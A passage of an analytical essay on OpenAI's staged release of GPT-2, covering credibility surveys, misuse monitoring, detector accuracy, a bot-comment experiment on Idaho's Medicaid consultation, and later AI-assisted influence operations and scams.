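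Howard had anticipated part of this when he wrote that showing a problem can be solved is usually the hard part in technology, and that solving it again is comparatively easy. OpenAI had shown that a larger model trained on varied web pages could write coherent prose, and its paper explained where to find the pages. OpenAI's refusal to share the weights then gave people a reason to reproduce the model themselves.

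None of this makes withholding the weights worse than publishing them immediately, which would have made the model public on 14 February, before any copier could have released it. OpenAI would probably have delayed the copies for longer if it had published nothing, or had left out the model's size and the source of its training text. But publishing nothing would have given nobody a warning, and outsiders could not have challenged a decision they did not know about. OpenAI wanted both to start a public discussion and to slow down imitation, and each aim interfered with the other.

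### What a copy costs now

The price of training a model as good as GPT-2 has since fallen sharply. In 2024, Karpathy used his open-source project llm.c to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 for $20 (Willison, 2024). By October 2025, 12 hours of training with his newer open-source project, nanochat, could produce a model slightly better than the full GPT-2, at about $24 an hour (Willison, 2025). Karpathy had cut the time to about three hours by January 2026, and the record table in the project's documentation (*nanochat*) lists about two hours for March 2026.

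| Date | Level reached | Training time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Full GPT-2 (original) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| May 2024 | Smallest GPT-2 only | 1.5 hours | $20 |
| October 2025 | Slightly above full GPT-2 | 12 hours | $290 |
| January 2026 | Slightly above full GPT-2 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | Slightly above full GPT-2 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

All the runs since 2024 used one rented server with eight graphics processors. The March run would cost closer to $15 on discounted spare capacity.

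The price of training GPT-2 fell about 600-fold from 2019 to January 2026, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), Karpathy attributed the fall to faster chips, more efficient software, better training methods and cleaner text. He thought further savings were quite possible.

The nanochat models from 2025 and 2026 match GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests, but they have a more modern design and different training text. The tests do not measure how well a model writes false news reports, so the cost figures are only a rough guide to what a propagandist would have to pay for a model of GPT-2's quality. The figures also leave out the months that Karpathy and other volunteers spent finding the improvements, though anyone can now use those improvements for free.

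If the cost of training a model starts at C and falls by a factor r each year, it comes within a budget B after

t = ln(C/B) / ln r years

For GPT-2, with C at $43,000 and r at 2.5, someone with $1,000 to spend would have had to wait about four years. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after five years. The second figure is speculative because Karpathy's rate comes from one small model that enthusiasts compete to train quickly, and larger models may not get cheaper as fast.

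The delay ended in 2019 because Google gave two students the computing they needed and they decided to publish their model. Falling prices played little part. If the cost of training fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, six months would have reduced it only from $43,000 to about $27,000, still far more than most students could pay. A developer who relies on cost to protect a withheld model can use the formula to estimate when people with small budgets will be able to train their own. The developer should treat that estimate as an upper limit, because one well-funded group can put an equivalent model online much sooner.

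## What nine months of study showed about the danger

When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it knew much more about the danger than it had in February. Researchers had asked hundreds of people whether they found GPT-2's news articles credible, OpenAI had watched online forums for signs of abuse, and several teams had built detectors. Solaiman and colleagues collected most of this work in their November report. The evidence suggested that many readers believed what GPT-2 wrote, but OpenAI had not found anyone using it to do harm.

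### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI produced some of the evidence itself and got much of the rest from its four partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed GPT-2's text, and the terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon was developing tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned. The November report includes detailed results only from Cornell and Middlebury.

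OpenAI reviewed partners' papers before publication and could block them on safety grounds, but the published summary of the terms does not define those grounds or name anyone who could overrule the company. Each partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its contract. Partners also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's liability was tightly limited. Strict terms made sense because a single leak would have made the model public, but they also let OpenAI block research that would inform its own decision about release.

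Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, ran the surveys with Miles McCain, the founder of the digital-rights group Politiwatch. According to the disclosure in the resulting journal paper, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), Kreps paid for the research from her own research funds. OpenAI gave the researchers early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement, and their co-author Miles Brundage worked for the company.

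Several of the partners' findings were awkward for a company preparing a release, so OpenAI evidently did not use its veto to block all unfavorable results, though outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked any. They could at least repeat the first Cornell survey without OpenAI's permission, because Kreps and McCain had used a version of GPT-2 that was already public.

### Whether readers believed the articles

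Kreps and McCain ran that survey in July 2019. *Not Your Father's Bots*, their *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted in Majalla, describes the disinformation campaign they imagined, in which a person writes the false opening of a story and GPT-2 writes the rest. They gave the 355-million-parameter model the first two paragraphs of a *New York Times* article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. The model wrote 20 continuations, and they chose the three that seemed most convincing.

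About 500 people then read the two opening paragraphs, followed by either one of these continuations or the rest of the real article. Of those who read the real article, 83% found it credible, compared with 72% for the most successful GPT-2 text and 58% for the least successful. About a quarter of the people who read the real article said they would share it on social media, and a similar proportion of those who read the least credible GPT-2 text said they would share that.

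Most readers in each group found the text they read credible, overlooking some glaring mistakes. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives two examples of factual errors in GPT-2's stories. One story called the congressman Ted Lieu chairman of a "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another said "DPRK", which stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Kreps and McCain said they filtered out stories with such errors, but both mistakes appear in the texts the appendix lists as used in the survey.

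This could mean that GPT-2 was very convincing or that the participants did not read closely. The survey cannot show which, because no group read a crude fake for comparison. Everyone also read two genuine paragraphs from the *New York Times* first, so their answers were partly about the newspaper's own writing. With about 125 people in each group, the 11-point gap between the best fake and the real article has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

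In later surveys, about 75% of readers found texts from the two largest models credible, roughly the same share as for the real article. But a person had again thrown away the bad texts beforehand, and OpenAI was more worried about text that a program could produce in bulk without supervision.

Kreps and McCain therefore ran an automated version on 16 and 17 October. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, starting from the first sentence of the same North Korea article. A short program removed advertisements and other clutter, but nobody selected the best stories. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10, which amounts to

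score = believable + accurate + clear − 2

Someone who gave the second-highest rating on all three questions would therefore produce a score of 7.

| Model (parameters) | Mean credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | not applicable |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The gain from the first model to the second was statistically significant, but the gain from the second to the third was not. Kreps and McCain expected that difference to become significant with more participants. The full model received a perfect score from 19 people, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. A propagandist who can choose among many stories cares more about the best ones than the average, but a difference of five people out of 200 could easily be due to chance.

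People's written comments help explain why the scores were so close. Many noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. Larger models improved more in accuracy than in believability or clarity, but readers cared less about accuracy. One reader of a story by the 355-million-parameter model thought it "seemed very well researched". Some people suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. The survey did not raise that possibility, so their silence is weak evidence that they could not tell.

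All these surveys used the same story about North Korea. The topic suited the researchers because Americans' concern about it rises and falls, so their opinions could change. Few readers can check details about North Korea from their own experience, and GPT-2 might have been less convincing about subjects they know, such as a local school or a popular football team. Kreps and McCain recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and these participants were better educated than the US population. The researchers thought this would make them more alert to errors, so the general public might have been easier to fool.

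The automated survey also had no group read the real article, so the full model's score of 6.91 can't be compared with a journalist's. It left out stories by the smallest model too, even though that was the only version OpenAI had published when it first withheld the others.

### Believing a story and changing one's mind

A reader can find an article credible without being influenced by it, so Kreps and colleagues tested influence in another experiment, using stories about migrants heading for the US border. The full model wrote the stories from openings taken from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the right-leaning Fox News and the Associated Press. Some readers saw a warning that the article might contain false or machine-written material.

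People trusted the stories that fitted their politics, and the warning made some of them more doubtful, but none of the stories changed their attitudes towards immigration much. This is probably the most reassuring result from the partnerships. It appeared in the journal a year after OpenAI released the full model.

Many Americans had firm opinions on immigration, and a single article is little exposure. Kreps and colleagues also noted that they had not tested text tailored to particular racial or ethnic groups, which Russia appeared to have targeted in the 2016 US election. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain added that propagandists may be trying to harden existing opinions, or to produce so much noise that people stop listening, rather than to change anyone's mind. A survey that measures opinions before and after a single article would miss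 both effects.

Much larger experiments have since supported the idea that extra size matters less and less as models grow. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 language models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which GPT-2 often failed to do.

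The later work does not fully explain the Cornell scores, however. Hackenburg and colleagues found a roughly logarithmic pattern, in which each doubling of a model's size adds about the same amount of persuasiveness. Each step in the Cornell survey roughly doubled the size of GPT-2, yet the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. The survey measured credibility rather than persuasion, and with 200 readers per model, some of the difference may be chance. OpenAI therefore had only limited evidence that increasing GPT-2's size no longer made it much more convincing.

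### Watching for misuse

Surveys show what GPT-2 could do in a propagandist's hands. To find out whether anyone was trying, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It also spoke to security experts and to officials in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues divided possible attackers into three tiers:

- people with few skills or resources, who might act out of ideology or curiosity
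- people with moderate programming skills, who could build something like a tool for posting spam
- skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments.

In the two lower tiers, OpenAI found people discussing ways to misuse GPT-2, such as spam and phishing, and a few announced explicit plans. But it found no working tools, no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale abuse. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May.

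Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to media attention after the February announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had brought the model to the attention of some of the people it was worried about. The evidence is mainly timing, and interest in any new program tends to fade after a few months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on its next model, GPT-3, adds some support, since the company kept monitoring and again found that talk of misuse rose and fell with press coverage.

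How much does it mean that OpenAI saw no working abuse? That depends on how likely an attacker was to mention it somewhere OpenAI was looking. Suppose that five people had built spam tools with GPT-2 and that each had a one-in-five chance of giving themselves away. The probability that OpenAI would have noticed none of them is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Solaiman and colleagues did not say how many forums or messages they covered, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate the real chance. They described public discussion as an early indicator of private development, which is reasonable for hobbyists who ask each other for help, but less so for a spam business that has no reason to advertise its methods.

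There may also have been little discussion of AI on criminal forums in 2019. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) found that 92.5% of the AI-related content it identified on Dread, a dark web forum, appeared after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, though that period covers only 38% of the time studied. Many of the search terms were names of later products, which exaggerates the contrast.

OpenAI's strongest evidence about the lower tiers was that it was still difficult to make GPT-2 produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them. Solaiman and colleagues thought this might change if somebody built an easy public service for generating text in bulk, which they compared to the DeepFakes app that let people without technical skills make fake videos. They called such a service a substantial threat but could not predict when it would arrive.

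Simple tools were already appearing. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) includes among its examples Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the public versions of GPT-2. Hagendorff called this trend "deskilling", because people need less and less knowledge to use such models. An attacker who lacked the skills in May might therefore have had them, or no longer needed them, by November.

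### Governments and other skilled attackers

OpenAI had the least information about state-backed groups, the attackers it considered most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, because such groups do not discuss their plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and said OpenAI could not devote significant resources to tracking them. They also mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not identify the governments or their purposes. These experiments may have been harmless, since governments also need to understand what their opponents could do.

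For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about such groups. The analysts had seen no discernible change in relevant operations since GPT-2's release. They thought language models might not be worth a large investment, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and because methods for controlling their output were at an early stage. This is better evidence than a lack of discussion on a forum, but it depends on analysts recognising machine-written text.

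A lack of interest would have held back potential misusers of GPT-2 more than a lack of ability. According to Route Fifty's *Report Highlights How AI Could Amplify Future Disinformation Campaigns* (2021), researchers judged that foreign governments, especially China's and Russia's, were well able to run a system like GPT-3, which was far larger and more expensive than GPT-2. Training one would be harder but almost certainly possible.

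OpenAI could not watch the most capable attackers, but this matters less to its release decision than it might seem. A government that could train its own copy did not need OpenAI's weights, and Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly the lower and middle tiers of attackers, which they could watch. The limitation matters a great deal to the question of whether machine-written text was dangerous in 2019, because OpenAI could report only that it had not seen the most capable attackers using it.

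### Extremist propaganda and bias

The Middlebury researchers studied the threat from a technically capable extremist group, an attacker somewhere between a forum amateur and a state in ability. They found that such a group could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda that mostly kept to the group's ideology. They tested this for white supremacism, jihadist Islamism, Marxism-Leninism and anarchism. OpenAI listed the result among its main findings when it released the full model.

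The Middlebury researchers' work shows more clearly than anything OpenAI published in February that GPT-2 could be used to produce extremist propaganda, but it does not show how effective that propaganda would be. The researchers measured whether the text resembled that of a particular movement. They had not yet done a planned survey of whether experts and other readers could tell it from the movement's own writing, and nobody tested whether it would attract recruits. The researchers were partly worried about volume, since extremists may try to swamp online conversations with posts whose exact wording hardly matters.

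Biased text can do harm even without an attacker. OpenAI's February email to journalists had mentioned biased language, and Solaiman and colleagues looked for it by giving GPT-2 a few openings and reading at least 100 continuations of each. GPT-2 usually made a "criminal" a man, for example, and tended to associate God with Christianity. Bias about gender, race or religion did not differ significantly between the two largest models. These tests were preliminary. OpenAI described the biases in the model card it published with the weights.

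### What the detectors could do

In May, OpenAI published a simple detector with a large set of GPT-2's outputs. It counts words and pairs of words and learns which ones are more common in machine-written text. In notes on the detector, Clark, Radford and Wu reported its accuracy when half the texts came from GPT-2 and half from people, so that guessing would score 50%:

| Model that wrote the text | Choosing from all words | Choosing from the 40 likeliest words |
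|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 88% | 97% |
| 355 million | 89% | 95% |
| 774 million | 77% | 94% |
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 93% |

Larger models were generally harder to detect, but the sampling method mattered more. When GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely words, it used too few proper names and too many pronouns, which made its text easier to detect. Accuracy was about 15% lower on passages of 500 characters, roughly one long paragraph. The detector's accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when OpenAI tested it on Amazon reviews generated by a fine-tuned version of the full model. About half of that drop occurred because the reviews were shorter.

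Solaiman and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which people had more trouble recognising machine-written text when it was made only from likely words, probably because it contains fewer odd choices. Software detects this kind of text most easily, so a forger who adjusts GPT-2 to fool readers makes its text easier for a detector to catch, which gives defenders a small advantage.

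OpenAI's RoBERTa-based detector from November did better. Its accuracy was about 95%, and it passed 90% once a text was about 70 words long. But it too depended on the sampling method. A version trained only on text made from the most likely words did no better than guessing on text for which GPT-2 chose from all words. OpenAI largely solved this by training the detector on text from a more varied sampling method, and found that it then worked well on text from the other methods.

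Even 95% is too low for a website that wants to remove machine-written posts automatically because, as with Grover, most flags are false when fakes are rare. If s is the proportion of posts that are synthetic, meaning machine-written, and a is the detector's accuracy on both kinds, the proportion of flagged posts that really are synthetic is

as / [as + (1 − a)(1 − s)]

On a website with a million posts, 1% of them synthetic, a detector that is right 95% of the time catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones. The share of correct flags rises quickly with accuracy:

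| Accuracy on both kinds | Posts flagged | Synthetic posts among them | Share synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59,000 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 99% | 19,800 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10,980 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 10,098 | 9,999 | 99% |

OpenAI said in August that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November it repeated that 95% accuracy was not enough without human judgment and information about the accounts involved. Large websites already used account information to fight spam written by people. This somewhat reassured Solaiman and colleagues that text that cost less to produce would not by itself make large-scale abuse possible.

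OpenAI published the new detector's code to help other researchers, but people disagree about whether the staged release helped or hindered their work. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2, said in August that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. OpenAI's published samples reduced the delay to countermeasures but did not remove it.

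### The reasons for the full release

OpenAI had several reasons for publishing the full model in November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other groups had already released larger models. People had found good uses for the smaller versions, including completing code and correcting grammar. OpenAI also wanted to finish its trial of staged release and help others study how to detect machine-generated text.

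OpenAI said the Cornell scores also made it "more inclined to release" the full model, because the gain in credibility over the 774-million-parameter version "seems low". This argument concerns the risk the full model would add to that of the smaller one.

The same finding weakens the case for publishing as well as the case against it. If the full model was barely better than the smaller versions at writing a news story, it may also have been barely better at helping an honest writer. The survey measured only credibility, so the full model could still have been more useful for research or for writing code. But OpenAI mostly inferred these benefits from what people had done with the smaller versions.

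A more serious problem is that OpenAI had set the baseline itself by publishing the 774-million-parameter model in August. Compared with that model, the full one gained 0.19 points. Compared with the version OpenAI had released in May, it gained 0.84, more than four times as much. A developer who compares each model only with the one before can keep finding small differences while the total grows. If d₁ to dₙ are the increases in risk at each step, the total increase is

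d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

A rule that lets a developer publish any model scoring less than 0.2 points above the last one would allow ten steps of 0.19 points each. Together they would add 1.9 points, more than twice the gap between the May model and the full GPT-2. The developer could get any model past such a rule by releasing enough intermediate sizes.

OpenAI had good reason in November to compare the full model with the one it had released in August. It could not take back the August model, so the added risk was the difference between the two. Withholding the full model because of harm that people could already do with the smaller one would have protected nobody. The comparison suits a single decision, but a developer also needs to limit the total added risk across releases, and it has to set that limit before the first one. OpenAI could have measured that total against the tools available to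 propagandists in February 2019, with allowance for anything other groups published in the meantime.

Under the step-by-step approach, a sudden jump in credibility or serious abuse of an earlier model could in principle have stopped a release. The biggest jump that Kreps and McCain measured was from the 355-million-parameter model to the 774-million-parameter one, but they measured it in October, about two months after OpenAI had published the larger model. OpenAI released that model in the same August post in which it said the first Cornell survey had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

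By then OpenAI was already planning the full release, which came 19 days after the automated survey finished. Worse results might have led OpenAI to withhold the model, but it never said what score would have been too high or how much abuse would have been too much. It went ahead despite Middlebury's finding that extremists could adapt GPT-2, perhaps because they could do the same with the versions already public.

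A model's size was also an imperfect guide to its danger. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse once people could fine-tune them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of later experiments, describes a case in which extra training let a smaller model match or beat a much larger one at persuasion. A small model adapted to a task may be more dangerous than a large one without that adaptation, so releasing the small one first is not always the cautious choice.

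People who approved of OpenAI's caution still disagreed about what staged release had achieved. When the first version of the report appeared in August, Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI called staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that it had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which others could easily copy, but might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute that helped build Grover, applauded the attempt at gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

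Jack Clark said researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes AI, and that OpenAI was producing one because none existed. The surveys, forum monitoring and detection tests gave later developers something to copy and improve, but nobody compared the time and money a propagandist would spend with and without GPT-2.

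## Whether harm followed the full release

From 5 November 2019, anyone could run the full GPT-2 without OpenAI's knowledge. There is very little evidence that people then used it to do harm. Propagandists and scammers later used stronger models, though much of the resulting propaganda reached few people.

### What people did with GPT-2

By the full release, OpenAI had found people discussing misuse but nobody carrying it out. Nine months later, Fagni, Falchi and colleagues reported in *TweepFake* (2020) that GPT-2 was writing posts on Twitter but that there was "still no misuse episode". They had searched the web, Twitter and the code-sharing site GitHub for accounts that mentioned automatic text generation, and kept those that imitated a particular person. This gave them 23 bots, at least ten of which ran on GPT-2. They collected 3,711 tweets from those ten, almost half from a single account.

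These bots were easy to find because their makers had disclosed what they were, in the account's profile or in published code. A propagandist would not do that, so the search was bound to find hobbyists and miss anyone concealing a bot.

Fake product reviews were another likely use, since OpenAI had itself shown GPT-2 writing them. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes a system in which GPT-2 generated many reviews from a real one and a second program discarded those that expressed a different opinion from the original. The 80 participants in a test found the remaining reviews as fluent as human ones and could not reliably pick out the fakes.

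GPT-2's fluency did not make it suitable for every purpose. *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025) tested it as a way to generate fake reviews for training a detector, prompting it with a review's title and keywords. For a review of a bathroom handle that kept falling off the wall, GPT-2 wrote "I got this for my son and he loves it!" Its output was often off-topic, and the paper used a later model, OPT, for its English reviews. A seller who wanted convincing praise for a specific product would have had the same problem unless someone checked the output.

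Much of the documented use of GPT-2 is legitimate research of this kind, on producing and detecting machine-written text. Programmers also use the model as a point of comparison, as Karpathy does in his nanochat project.

### A thousand comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan

Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate, gave the clearest demonstration of what GPT-2 could do outside a laboratory when he used it to flood government websites with comments. US agencies must invite public comments before they make many decisions, and Weiss had seen how much effort advocacy groups put into submitting good ones. In Harvard's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he said he wanted agencies to understand the possible consequences of their policies.

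He chose a consultation on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, published in December 2019, he describes how he did it:

1. He downloaded 18,896 comments that people in 17 other states had sent about similar plans, and replaced the names of places and governors with Idaho's.
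2. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on the comments, using free code that another programmer had put online.
3. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.
4. A short program submitted these one at a time, with random pauses, between 26 and 30 October.

The website accepted all 1,001 comments. It seems to have blocked Weiss's laptop after the first 897, so he sent the remaining 104 through computers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His program's comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 in the consultation. On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, he told the agency about them and withdrew them.

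Weiss then tested whether people could recognise GPT-2's comments. He showed participants recruited online six easy examples, three of them obviously machine-written. The 108 people who got at least five right then judged 20 comments each, from a random pool of 50 by GPT-2 and 50 from other senders. They were right 49.63% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They answered "bot" for 31% of GPT-2's comments and 33% of the others. Some genuine comments looked automatic because the sender had left in the words "[Insert Comment Here]" from a campaign group's form.

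Participants saw only comments that Weiss had selected, and they spent 13.5 seconds on each. But a campaigner could select comments in the same way. Weiss kept about half of what he read, so he read roughly two comments for each one he used. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about six hours, while writing all 1,001 comments by hand at two minutes each would take 33 hours. He put the cost of the whole operation, excluding the survey, at less than $100.

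This is close to the use Eric Zelikman had warned of in February. But Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had published on the first day, and his bot had finished before the full model came out, so the case does not support OpenAI's decision to withhold the larger models. Fine-tuning on nearly 19,000 relevant comments made up for the model's small size, and staged release did nothing to prevent that.

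Weiss showed that the attack would work, but a campaigner also needs a reason to prefer it to existing methods. In 2017, US regulators received 22 million comments on their plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and simple search-and-replace programs had produced more than 21 million of them. Such a program fills each slot in a template from a list of similar phrases. With eight slots and three phrases for each, it can write

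3⁸ = 6,561

versions of one sentence. GPT-2's comments had no such template to give them away. Yet the regulators voted for repeal that December even though researchers had already reported the fakes, so the crude method had not obviously put anyone at a disadvantage.

The flood of computer-generated comments that Weiss feared also did not seem to arrive quickly. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law-review article, recommended new precautions for agencies but concluded that such comments were not yet a crisis. Agencies have to answer the relevant points people raise and do not count comments as votes, which limits what a campaigner gains from sending a thousand of them.

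### A propaganda site switches to GPT-3

The best field evidence about machine-written propaganda comes from DC Weekly, a site that used GPT-3. It looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation, and all its journalists were fictional. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets, such as the Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the outlets' names with its own. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten articles instead. One of that day's articles carried a note that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it.

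In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site's output before and after this switch, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. They found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day once it used GPT-3. For the earlier period, they used the site's busier months and left out a lull that would have inflated the figure.

The operators also used the model to score articles for importance and to slant mainstream reports. The site accidentally published some of their instructions, including one to favour Republicans and another to be cynical about NATO. GPT-3 let the site draw on new sources by rewriting Fox News articles and translating Russian-language state media.

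To measure the range of subjects, Wack and colleagues sorted the words of the articles into 28 topics and calculated the entropy of each article,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₈ ln p₂₈)

where p₁ to p₂₈ are the shares of the article that belong to each topic. An article on one topic scores zero, and one that mixes many topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how mixed each article is. A site that covered 28 subjects in 28 separate articles would score zero, so the wider choice of sources is better evidence of greater breadth.

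Finally, 880 Americans each read an article about the war in Ukraine from before or after the site's switch to GPT-3. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and both groups found the site equally credible. GPT-3 more than doubled the site's output without measurably reducing its persuasiveness, even though professional partisan writers had written most of the older articles.

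That supports much of what OpenAI had feared in 2019. However, the study covers only one site, has no readership figures, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time. DC Weekly's real successes were about a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper to people who followed links to those stories.

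### How far later operations reached

OpenAI now publishes regular reports on people it bans for misusing its models. It rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay on one platform and spread no further, to 6. The first five operations it reported, in May 2024, all scored 2 or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Some of the operations it described in 2026 spread much further.

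| Reported | Activity | Category | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower | Little impact |
| June 2026 | Chinese posts about US tariffs and ChatGPT | 1 | Little or no response to most posts |
| August 2026 | Russian promotion of a supposed research institute | Low 3 | Few views of typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
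| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | 2 | Few likes, views or replies |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under seven false names | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 | Press stories, fact-checks and official denials |

The ratings do not measure how much AI contributed. In most cases, the Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

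In one case, the operators claimed to have posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Anyone could have written such an email without a language model. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against believing the operators' claims of success.

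Some propagandists, such as those behind the institute in the August report, need little original text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles on the institute's website, 34 of which were copies of work published elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts advertising the site.

Mass posting has mostly drawn little engagement. OpenAI found that the main X account of one operation, which posed as an African news service, had 172 followers and had never received more than four reposts. The operation's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views altogether, but nobody appeared to have shared them. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI compared posts that one operation had generated in the same batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the posting account's popularity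 seemed to matter much more than the use of AI.

The harm is easiest to see in fraud. The same report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over, using ChatGPT to translate and to write messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate on what the scammers typed, which it could not check. Romance scams are much older than language models, so some of these men might have lost their money anyway.

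People have also used language models for phishing, one of the misuses OpenAI listed in February 2019. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to help with phishing and malware. It also links an actor OpenAI had banned the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, so losing access to one company's model had not stopped that actor.

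### What a lack of known abuse can prove

Investigators discovered these later cases in ways that would rarely work for GPT-2. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, but someone who runs GPT-2 on a laptop leaves no record with any company. DC Weekly revealed that it was using a language model by printing notes the model had written while following instructions. GPT-2 continues a text rather than following instructions, so it would seldom have produced such notes.

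The Chinese campaign in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much misuse of AI can stay hidden. It involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and used AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI learned this largely because one person also used ChatGPT to edit reports on the work. ChatGPT had refused to help that person plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but later reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it.

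Still, a failure to find something tells us more if we had a good chance of finding it. Suppose that a is the probability we gave to abuse before looking, and d is the chance that we would have noticed it. If we notice nothing, the probability that it happened anyway is

a(1 − d) / [a(1 − d) + (1 − a)]

If we start with a 50% probability that a given abuse of GPT-2 happened, the lack of reports lowers it by an amount that depends on how likely the abuse was to be detected. For a spammer who used GPT-2 for a few weeks, the chance of detection might be 20%, and the probability falls only to 44%. For a campaign that flooded large websites for months, the chance of detection might be 90%, and the probability falls to 9%. These values are guesses, but they show why a lack of reports is weak evidence against small abuses and fairly strong evidence against large ones.

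Large campaigns leave traces that people other than the developer can find. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey of threats and detection methods, notes that a website can recognise machine-written text more easily by testing many comments from the same user or internet address together. From 2019, researchers also had detectors trained on GPT-2 output, and fraud victims complain. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-2 did widespread damage without anyone noticing, but quite possible that some people used it for spam or fake reviews that nobody traced.

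### Three explanations

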